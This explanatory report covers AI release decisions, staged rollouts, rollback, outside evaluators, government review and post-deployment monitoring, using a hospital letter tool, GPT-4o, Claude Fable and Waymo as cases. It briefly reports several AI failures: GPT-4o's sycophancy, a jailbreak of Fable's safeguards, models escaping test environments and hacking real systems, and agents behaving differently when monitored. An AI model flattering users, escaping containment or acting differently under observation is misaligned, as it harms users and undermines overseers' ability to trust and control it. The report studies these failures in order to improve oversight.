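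A company can also change its rules. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's change log that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic's reason, that rushing makes tests worse, is sensible, but a company that sets its own deadlines can always find such a reason to extend them.

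In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its safety goals almost three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past its classifiers that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward scheme. Weeks later, it decided the classifiers were not good enough for its next models. This doesn't contradict the announcement, since a better method of attack should expose more weaknesses, but Anthropic set the goal, did the work and judged the result itself.

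Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defends looser promises, arguing that voluntary practices can still shape regulation. If several developers adopt a protection, lawmakers will find it easier to require it of everyone, even if no company has committed to keeping it.

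The events of 2026 partly support each side. Both companies accepted commercial costs that no outsider had forced on them, so self-judgement has some value. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after Anthropic's summer pause that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He seems right to me about what is missing, because outsiders could not have predicted any of these delays from the published frameworks, and they can't tell how many similar cases ended in a release.

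### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). To address this, he proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees.

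Anthropic and OpenAI offer outside evaluators different terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. Johnson names SecureBio and Accenture among the organisations taking part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

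An evaluator with this access can discover problems that a written report would not reveal, such as a company leaving out an awkward test result or not operating a safeguard as described. But evaluators cannot block a release. They can only embarrass the company, and a delay in publication could mean that the public learns of a problem after the launch. They will also miss whatever falls outside the agreed scope. Because the arrangement is voluntary, an evaluator who wants to keep the access has some reason to be tactful. Amodei has called for a law requiring all frontier companies to admit evaluators.

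Anthropic's policy provides for another outside check, a published review of its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. They see an almost unredacted report and may criticise it freely, as long as they keep confidential details secret. However, Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The timing also weakens the check, because reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, around the time it goes to the board, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

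### Review by the US government

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review before release. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI expected the limited release to last a couple of weeks.

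The company cooperated but objected to making the process permanent, arguing that such reviews keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. That is a real drawback when attackers may already have similar tools from elsewhere. Choosing customers one at a time also controls who gets a model but doesn't make it safer, so the protection ends at general release.

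A review of this kind can slow a release and give officials time to prepare for new hacking skills. But companies submit their models voluntarily, so the review cannot stop a company that declines to take part. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees but expects the judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A regulator would have the same incomplete tests as the companies, but it would not profit from the release.

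Even a compulsory review at release would come too late to prevent some harms. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. The power Amodei proposes would therefore also cover training and internal use.

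## How should a release be widened, and when should it be withdrawn?

In a staged rollout, a system that has passed its release gate goes first to a small group of users, and the developer widens the release step by step if nothing goes wrong. The hospital might switch on the letter tool in one clinic, then in five, then everywhere.

Online services usually choose the first users of a new version at random, often about 1% of the total. Everyone else keeps the old version, so staff can run an A/B test, comparing the two versions on the same days. Comparing the new version with last month's figures would be less reliable, since a school holiday or an election can change what people ask a chatbot. Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random group because keen users may forgive faults that would annoy others.

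If the main worry is misuse, developers often start with vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. This keeps the system away from most attackers. But security experts at a few dozen organisations won't use a model the way the public will, so the developer learns less about ordinary faults.

A stopping rule defines in advance which results will halt the rollout. The hospital could decide that the clinic will go back to sorting letters by hand if the tool misses more than a set number of urgent ones in a month. For a severe harm, the rule might be to stop after one case and investigate.

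Rollback means returning users to the old version. It is quick only if the old version is ready to run and can still read the data. If the new letter tool has written flags into patient records in a new format, the old version may not be able to read them.

### What 1% of users can reveal

Suppose a service handles 1 million conversations a day and gives a new version to 1% of them, or 10,000. The old version makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 conversations, and the new one makes it twice as often. Staff know the old rate well from the other 99% of conversations, so they expect an average of one mistake a day in the test group, but the new version makes two.

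A single day with two mistakes proves nothing. After t days, the expected count is t if the new version is no worse and 2t if the rate has doubled. Counts of rare, independent events vary from their expected value with a standard deviation equal to its square root. Staff want a rule that stops a sound release only 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test) and catches the doubling 80% of the time (80% power). The gap between the two expected counts then has to cover 1.645 standard deviations of the lower count and 0.842 of the higher:

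t = 1.645√t + 0.842√(2t)

√t = 1.645 + 1.191 = 2.836

t ≈ 8 days

Staff would stop the rollout if they saw 13 or more mistakes in eight days. That rule detects a doubling of the mistake rate 81% of the time and stops a sound release 6% of the time. No threshold gives exactly 5%, because mistakes come in whole numbers.

If the fault is 100 times rarer, detection takes 100 times as long. The table gives the time needed to detect a doubling from each starting rate.

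| Share of users | From 1 in 10,000 | From 1 in 100,000 | From 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 days | 80 days | Over 2 years |
| 10% | 19 hours | 8 days | 80 days |
| 100% | 2 hours | 19 hours | 8 days |

A staged rollout catches common faults but misses rare ones. A company that spends eight days at 1% and another eight at 10% will probably notice a doubling of faults that previously occurred once in 100,000 conversations. The rarest faults can be detected only once the release reaches everyone. Larger increases are easier to spot, but even a tenfold rise, from 1 to 10 per million conversations, would take about a month to detect at 1%.

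Detecting a doubling in the rate of mistakes takes about 16 actual mistakes, however many people have the new version. A small test group gives staff more time to react. If they need one day to check the figures and another to roll back, the common fault affects four more conversations when 1% of users have the new version, compared with 400 at full release.

These times are also optimistic because they assume that staff notice every mistake. If staff learn of only one in ten, eight days becomes 80. Staff who check the count every day and stop the first time it looks unusual will halt much more than 5% of sound releases. The same happens if they watch many measures at once. With 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A good stopping rule therefore specifies which measures count and when staff will look at them.

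The hospital has far less data. If its first clinic receives 100 letters a day, two of them urgent, staff would need about 70 urgent letters to detect that the tool was missing 20% of them instead of 10%. Collecting that many would take about 35 days, and they would have to read every unflagged letter to find the misses.

### An update that users liked

A large enough test group does not help if staff measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published within days, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company then published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

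OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

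The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company weighed the few testers' unease against the encouraging results and decided to launch the model.

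A bigger A/B test would probably only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because the company had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to judge it. People tend to enjoy flattery in the moment, so the model's flattery could raise its score.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching feedback and internal signals, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

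Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future. Its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that behaviour can now block a launch there.

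### Vetted users first

Anthropic has widened access to its most capable models by type of user and by subject. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing partners its twin, Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

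Misuse classifiers made the public version possible. At launch, Anthropic reported that they passed requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned a third arrangement, which would give selected biologists the model without its biology safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. The company can therefore widen access to one dangerous skill without widening access to another. By November, cybersecurity and life sciences had separate verification programmes.

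Before the June launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. Those results concern Fable's safeguards. Mythos relies more on the vetting, which can't rule out a careless employee or a stolen password. By default, Anthropic keeps conversations with both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

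The launch lasted three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

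Using the researchers' method, Fable had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the code. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, and Fable became available again on 1 July.

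Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would rate a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

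The Amazon finding would presumably score low on this scale for what it adds to existing tools. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a standard that gives that result, but writing down the criteria before the next dispute would still be an improvement.

### Weights that nobody can take back

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o, and Anthropic could suspend Fable, because both companies run their models on computers they control. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, for anyone to download. If they later find a fault, they can publish a corrected version, but they can't delete the copies people already have or make anyone switch. The Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator, Roetzer, as saying of the GPT-4o episode that with an open model, "you can't roll these things back".

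Safeguards outside the model are no more secure. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out the misuse classifier. A developer also can't reliably limit an initial release to 1% of users, because anyone who has the file can copy it. One of the models that matched Fable on the disputed task was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights, so no order to Anthropic could have made that skill unavailable.

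Some users benefit from the permanence of downloaded weights. Fable's customers lost access for almost three weeks in June because of a dispute that had nothing to do with most of them. A hospital that had built its letter tool on downloaded weights could have kept using it.

A developer who intends to publish weights can still widen the release in stages by first running the model as an online service. That might reveal a fault like GPT-4o's in days. But rare faults could still go unnoticed, and the developer can't roll back the model once the weights are published. The case for publishing therefore has to rest on the worst harm the model could do, as well as on how it has behaved so far.

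### How Waymo widened its service

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began as a Google research project in 2009 and has the longest public record of a staged rollout in AI. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a safety driver, six have received one to test without, and only Waymo operates driverless cars under a deployment permit. Carrying paying passengers also requires approval from the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC (2026), which in August approved a filing that Waymo had submitted in January.

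Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. In their first million miles without a driver, its cars had two collisions serious enough to report to the police, according to Waymo (2023). The cars kept to ordinary streets until November 2025, when Waymo began offering freeway trips in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, starting with riders who had opted in to new features (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025).

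A year later, Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists 13 areas, five of which had freeway service.

### Is it safer than human drivers?

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, using police records and official mileage estimates. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people never report.

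*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, made an early version of this comparison, covering 7.14 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has since done its own study, which it summarises in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Difference from human drivers |
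|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, to October 2023 | 7.14 million | Any injury | 85% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |

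The percentage has barely changed since the 2023 result, but the evidence is far stronger because the latest result is based on about 180 injury crashes rather than about three. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Agreement with the IIHS on injuries is also reassuring, although both studies start from crash reports that the companies file themselves.

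The results vary more by city. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes, and Waymo's weighting towards busy districts may explain part of the gap. In Austin, the IIHS found 4% more crashes, but the sample was small. The IIHS researchers also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and kept 22% of the 736 they considered across all companies.

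Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including those who are drunk or half asleep, so neither shows how it compares with a sober, attentive driver. Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the same distance.

The IIHS's main criticism is that companies have to report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The institute doesn't think the present system could monitor a large expansion.

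Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, which is its most important limit for a decision about them. Having 82 per cent fewer injury crashes on city streets is good evidence for opening in another city with similar streets, but it is little evidence of how the cars will handle a closed lane at 65 miles an hour.

### Recalls by software update

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, one day short of a year after freeway service began. It did so because three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every other market. The restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's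 *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Because Waymo had added freeways as a separate step, the state could stop freeway trips without closing the whole service. There had been earlier warnings. Potter reports that Waymo had already halted freeway trips in California once that year, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company had also recalled thousands of cars after some drove past signs showing that a ramp was closed.

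In a recall of this kind, the company files a notice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and sends new software to the fleet. Cars rarely have to go to a garage. In November Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the software update for this second problem on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall.

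Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, so these failures would not have appeared in its crash comparison. A stopping rule based only on crashes would have let the freeway rollout continue.

A software fix can reach a fleet quickly, but showing that it worked takes longer. In 2025 Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. The company said it had installed a fix throughout the fleet by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

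The fix was clearly incomplete. To tell whether it helped at all, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update, because Waymo was expanding and more cars will meet more school buses. Even then, an answer could take months. If a fleet of constant size had been passing one stopped bus a week, three weeks without an incident would be good evidence that a fix had eliminated the fault. Showing that a fix had halved the rate of incidents would take about 20 weeks, more than half a school year.

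## How is a system watched once it is in use?

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system in real use. The survey that traced its history to DevOps, from NIST (the US government's institute for standards and measurement), is mainly about what people find hard in monitoring. For the survey, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by more than 250 people from companies, universities and government agencies. They sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring. The table shows how each kind applies to the letter tool.

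| Kind of monitoring | What it covers | A question about the letter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it still catch 90% of urgent letters? |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Do all 1,000 letters reach it each day? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do staff still open flagged letters the same day? |
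| Security | Attacks and misuse | Have some doctors learned which words always get a flag? |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Is the hospital using it only for its intended purpose? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Do patients from some districts now wait longer? |

The survey collects opinions and does not test which methods work, but many participants had similar complaints. They often didn't know what to measure or which tools to trust. They had no common way of sharing incidents, and felt that incident monitoring relied too much on news coverage. They also worried that close monitoring would mean reading people's private material. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers are neglecting a problem practitioners face.

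### Comparing new data with old

The easiest method to automate compares a system's recent inputs with those from a reference period, such as the hospital's month of shadow mode. The software could record each letter's length and language, the patient's age, and whether the letter is handwritten. A statistical test then estimates how likely a difference this large would be if nothing had changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes basing all monitoring of medical AI on statistical tests of this kind.

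Comparing a system's recent inputs and outputs with earlier ones doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it can give an early warning. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took before and after COVID-19 arrived. An AI classifier's average accuracy barely changed, but the comparison detected the shift in the data, though with a delay.

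The method needed a lot of data. When the team artificially raised the share of male patients, the method detected a 40% increase with samples of 4,000 images but never detected an increase with samples of 500. A small hospital could take months to produce 4,000 chest X-rays. Sensitivity also varied in ways the team could not explain. The method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%.

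A monitor can raise an alarm about a system's data even when the system has not got worse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal data of two X-ray classifiers in a way that could not affect their answers. A monitor of the internal data raised the alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs never did. When the researchers altered the images themselves, for example by blurring them, the internal monitor raised the alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. Those percentages come from artificial changes and would differ in a hospital, but the first result follows from the mathematics of the classifier.

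In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to avoid such false alarms by measuring how much several predictive models disagree about the new data. But even a perfect comparison of inputs would miss some faults. If the hospital changes its rules on which symptoms count as urgent, the letters will look the same, but the tool will be wrong about more of them.

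### Control charts

A control chart plots a measurement over time and triggers an alarm when the measurement crosses a limit. Suppose the hospital charts how many urgent letters the tool misses every four days. With 20 urgent letters a day and a 90% catch rate, it should expect eight misses. If the alarm sounds at 13, chance alone will set it off about six times a year. Raising the limit to 17 reduces that to about once every three years, but if misses doubled, the alarm would take about nine days on average to sound, instead of five. Some teams use CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations and so can reveal a slow decline that never crosses the limit in any one period.

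Control charts of accuracy are not designed to raise an alarm when a change leaves accuracy intact. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports charts for a hospital's blood-culture tool over the year ending in September 2022. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease that was not in the tool's training data, and hospital practice was changing monthly. The charts raised no alarm, and the tool's accuracy was about the same as in its original tests.

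A chart of the average can hide a failure in a small group. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, lists this as a common problem. If one urgent letter in 50 is handwritten and the tool begins to miss all of those, its overall catch rate falls only from 90% to about 88%. The hospital would have to chart handwritten letters separately to notice the failure.

Counting how often a system runs can show that it has stopped, though not whether its results are right. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms it built, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. One algorithm's weekly count fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. Another stopped after a change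 to the clinic's computer systems, and the team retired it because a similar model was already available. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often discovered missing results themselves.

### Audits and complaints

In a random audit, people check a random sample of the system's decisions by hand. This can uncover unexpected kinds of error that no user has noticed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting AI clear normal X-rays in Britain without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists still read a random selection of the cleared ones. Reports of harm alone would probably not be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

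The urgent letters that the letter tool misses are all among the 933 a day it doesn't flag, so those are the ones to sample. Audits are slow to reveal rare errors. A clerk who read a random tenth of the unflagged letters, about 93 a day, would find a missed urgent one roughly once every five days.

Complaints require fewer resources to collect and sometimes reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, but a single complaint rarely explains much. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists reported repeated crashes of an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. Each crash looked different, but when the team examined a year's failures together, it found that most involved unusually large or finely sliced images from a new kind of scanner. A crash raised the median time for the work from 19 minutes to 44. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began developing a new model.

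Anthropic had a similar difficulty in August 2025, when it could not at first distinguish complaints about its three serving faults from the usual variation in feedback. Slow replies to complaints can also damage trust. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to problems with Claude Code the following spring.

Users can't report problems they don't notice. A patient whose letter waits in a pile, for example, doesn't know that a tool passed over it. People also tend not to report faults they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Asking everyone for feedback only partly helps, because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, as a participant in a NIST workshop pointed out.

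### Summarising conversations without reading them

A company with millions of chatbot users can't read all their conversations, and most users would not want it to. Anthropic's answer is Clio, a system that uses AI models to summarise what people do with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
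2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model gives each remaining cluster a title and a description, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
5. Software arranges the clusters under broader headings so that staff can browse them.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

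Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. It led staff to a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules. It also helped staff check Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which had been wrongly flagging advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often failing to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

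Clio is much worse at finding rare events than common ones. If an analysis discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, it will miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, because a sample of a million would contain only about ten examples. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't establish what a user intends, or what the user does after the conversation ends. The published results exclude business customers.

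Clio's privacy protection also has limits. In the team's audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final clusters, but Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on extracting private information from such summaries, challenges the protection. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. That makes sense for catching abusers, but users whose conversations are investigated get less privacy than the general description of Clio suggests.

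### When the truth arrives late

Control charts of accuracy require the right answers, which can take a long time to arrive. In payment fraud, companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated monitor detected a model's decline soon after it began when outcomes were known at once, but never detected it when they came a month late. However, the simulation ended shortly after the first delayed outcomes arrived. In real use, the monitor would eventually have detected the decline, but the harm would have continued until then.

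The letter tool shows how much harm a delay can do. If the hospital has cut the clerks who used to read unflagged letters promptly, it won't learn that one was urgent until a specialist sees the patient 30 days later. Suppose the tool's catch rate then falls one day from 90% to 80%, perhaps because a large practice has redesigned its letters. With 20 urgent letters a day, the tool would miss four a day instead of two.

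The staged-rollout calculation applies here too. To detect a doubling, staff need enough letters to expect eight misses at the old rate:

- **All outcomes:** 8 ÷ 2 = 4 days of letters, plus the 30-day wait, makes 34 days. At two extra misses a day, that is 68 extra misses.
- **A 10% audit of outcomes:** the sample would normally contain 0.2 misses a day, so staff need 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 days of letters. With the 30-day wait, that makes 70 days and 140 extra misses.

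Staff could reduce the second figure by about five days if they also counted the urgent letters in the sample. They would save far more time by having somebody judge the sampled letters the day they arrive instead of waiting for outcomes.

| What the hospital checks | Time to detect the fall | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for all patients | 34 days | 68 |
| Outcomes for a random 10% | 70 days | 140 |
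| A random 10% of unflagged letters, read the same day | 40 days | 80 |
| A random 20% of unflagged letters, read the same day | 20 days | 40 |
| Only the number of flags | About 100 days | About 200 |

Reading 20% of the unflagged letters would take one clerk about six hours a day, and it would reveal the problem sooner than waiting for complete information that arrives a month late. The clerk has to judge whether each letter is urgent without having seen the patient, so some judgements will be wrong.

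The last row shows a proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for a slow one. When the catch rate falls to 80%, the tool flags about 65 letters a day instead of 67, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The number of flags is still worth watching because it would reveal a broken scanner within a day. Other proxies estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. Badea and colleagues warn that a proxy and the errors can each change without the other.

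Waiting for outcomes does the most harm when a fault is severe. If the catch rate fell to 50%, one day's outcomes would probably be enough to show it, but they would arrive a month later, after about 250 extra misses. A same-day audit of 10% of cases would probably reveal the fault within a week, after fewer than 60 extra misses.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Even when outcomes are known, they can be misleading, because people act on a system's warnings. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients are heading for septic shock, in which a severe infection causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Without extra treatment, 60 of them would go into shock. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of these cases, so only 20 patients go into shock. In the hospital's records, only 20% of the warnings appear correct, although 60% of them were.

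*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose warnings lead to effective treatment as a "victim of its own success". The model looks less accurate the better the treatment works, because patients it flagged as high-risk recover. If engineers retrain it on the new records, it may learn that similar patients are at low risk, and doctors who trust it may stop treating them.

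A model's predictions can also look accurate while its use harms patients. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide which patients with failing lungs should get ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood. The hospital does not offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. After more cases like this, engineers retrain the model, which then predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Its predictions look excellent, but some of those patients might have lived with the treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when a model can stay accurate in use and still do harm, and that a loss of accuracy can even be a sign of benefit.

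*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that the sepsis warning system TREWS estimates a patient's risk under standard care alone. Once doctors give a patient extra care, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so a hospital can't judge a model like this by comparing its predictions with what happened.

The cleanest solution is a trial in which randomly chosen wards use the model and the others don't. The hospital can then compare how many patients go into shock in each group, regardless of what the model predicted. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A cheaper approach is to record who received treatment and correct for it statistically, but this works only if the records include whatever influenced the doctors' decisions. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring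 the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six ways of monitoring a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. In their simulations, the choice of measure and data affected how quickly the monitor detected a fault. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest recording how often staff follow the warnings. If they nearly always do, an apparent loss of accuracy could mean that the warnings are helping staff prevent shock.

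The letter tool has a milder version of this problem. If a specialist sees a patient early, the patient may recover so easily that the flag later looks unnecessary. The hospital should therefore count a letter as urgent if it justified an early appointment, regardless of how ill the patient later became.

### One task or thousands

The letter tool has one task, and somebody eventually learns whether each letter was urgent. A general-purpose model might write a program, explain a contract and discuss a divorce. Its developer rarely learns whether any of the answers helped, and no single catch rate covers all these tasks. According to Rao and colleagues, practitioners find that each use needs its own measures, which makes it hard to build common monitoring tools.

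Changes in the data are also harder to interpret with a chatbot. If the hospital's letters suddenly double in length, something has probably happened to the scanner or the template, but messages to a chatbot may double in length simply because people have found a new use for it. The change might be harmless or the beginning of a new kind of misuse, and staff would have to read the conversations, or summaries of them, to find out.

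Good results in one setting are weak evidence of how a system will perform in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiment in having Claude run a small office shop. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the offices of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An agent may also behave differently when it detects that it is being monitored, which is not a concern with a letter-sorting tool.

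### Who can see what

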